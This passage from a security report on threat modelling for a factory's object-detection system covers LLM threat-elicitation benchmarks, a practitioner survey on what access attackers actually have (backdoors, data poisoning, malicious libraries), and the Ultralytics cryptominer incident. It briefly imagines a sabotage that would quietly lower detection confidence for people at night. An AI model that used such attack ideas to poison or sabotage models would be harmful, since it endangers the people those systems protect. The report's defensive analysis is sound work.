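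They counted a flaw as covered if a threat described either the flaw or the condition that made it exploitable. By that rule, the YOLOv7 scenarios would cover perhaps eight of the eleven security findings. The comparison is loose because the reviewers had used the scenarios to help decide where to look.

Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) got less favourable results in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*. They compared 56 threat models from six tools with threat lists by novices and experts for two biometric identification systems. The tools did poorly overall and worst on the threats that experts had found. Much of the disagreement with Adamov and colleagues may come from the different standards of comparison, since threats on an expert's list are often subtler than flaws planted for practice.

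Other researchers gave language models the easier task of sorting given threats to 5G phone networks into the six STRIDE categories. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested five models, and the best reached 72% accuracy. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not well enough to rely on. Models have improved quickly since these tests, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

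For the factory, a language model looks useful for suggesting threats the team forgot. Somebody still has to discard the suggestions that don't apply, and only the team knows details such as a contractor having the settings password.

### What attackers can reach in practice

A threat model can also fail by assuming access that attackers rarely have. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions in academic research.

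Of these practitioners, 71.6% said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said that it was public. Researchers usually assume far more. In 20 of 32 backdoor papers that the survey draws on, the attacker alters 10% to 30% of the training data. The table shows how many practitioners meet the basic condition for each kind of attack:

| Attack | Condition | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|
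| Misleading inputs, made with full knowledge of the model | Outsiders can reach the model and its inputs | 4.1% |
| Backdoor through the training data | Outsiders can reach the training data and the live inputs | 4.7% |
| Misleading inputs, made without the model | Outsiders can reach the inputs only | 34.6% |
| Backdoor in a pretrained model | The team fine-tunes somebody else's model | 48.1% |
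| Malicious library | The team uses open-source code | 88.8% |

The last two rows show that practitioners are exposed but don't prove that they are vulnerable, because a team may check what it downloads. Even so, nearly nine in ten practitioners use the kind of software that the Ultralytics attacker exploited, and fewer than one in twenty fit the assumptions usually made about backdoor attacks. Almost half start from somebody else's model, a case that the YOLOv7 scenarios left out.

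The 4.7% figure is probably too low for teams like the factory's, because it counts only direct access to the final training set. An attacker can also alter public data before a team collects it. Among practitioners who kept their training data closed, 10% took more than three quarters of it from public sources and 47.1% took none, so this risk varies greatly between teams.

The survey covers all kinds of AI, and most respondents worked with inputs much smaller than photographs. They were mainly in Europe and North America and described their own practices. About a quarter left at least one of the access questions blank. The answers date from 2023, and practices may have changed since.

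### Attacks that nobody notices

The known incidents suggest that attackers steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency but leave training data alone, though people can only report the attacks they notice. People noticed the Ultralytics miner because it used so much processing power that Google's Colab service blocked some users' accounts. The first complaint came less than three hours after the release.

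Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten companies get a cryptominer and ten others get a poisoned dataset, and that a company has a 90% chance of noticing a miner and a 5% chance of noticing poisoning. On average, the public record would contain nine miners, and there would be a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that it contained no poisoning.

Nobody knows how often real attacks happen. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100, but discarded the answers as uninformative because they spread widely around 50. They also cite an earlier survey that reported cases of poisoning in industry, so the lack of a confirmed case in a public vision dataset doesn't mean that poisoning never happens.

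The attacker who compromised Ultralytics could have added a few lines that lowered the detector's confidence for every person it found at night. This would have used no extra processing power and given Colab no reason to block anyone, but it would also have earned the attacker nothing. A cryptocurrency miner makes money on any computer it reaches, whereas a detector that misses people is useful only to someone with a particular target. Attacks that are hard to notice may therefore be missing from the record partly because they are rare.
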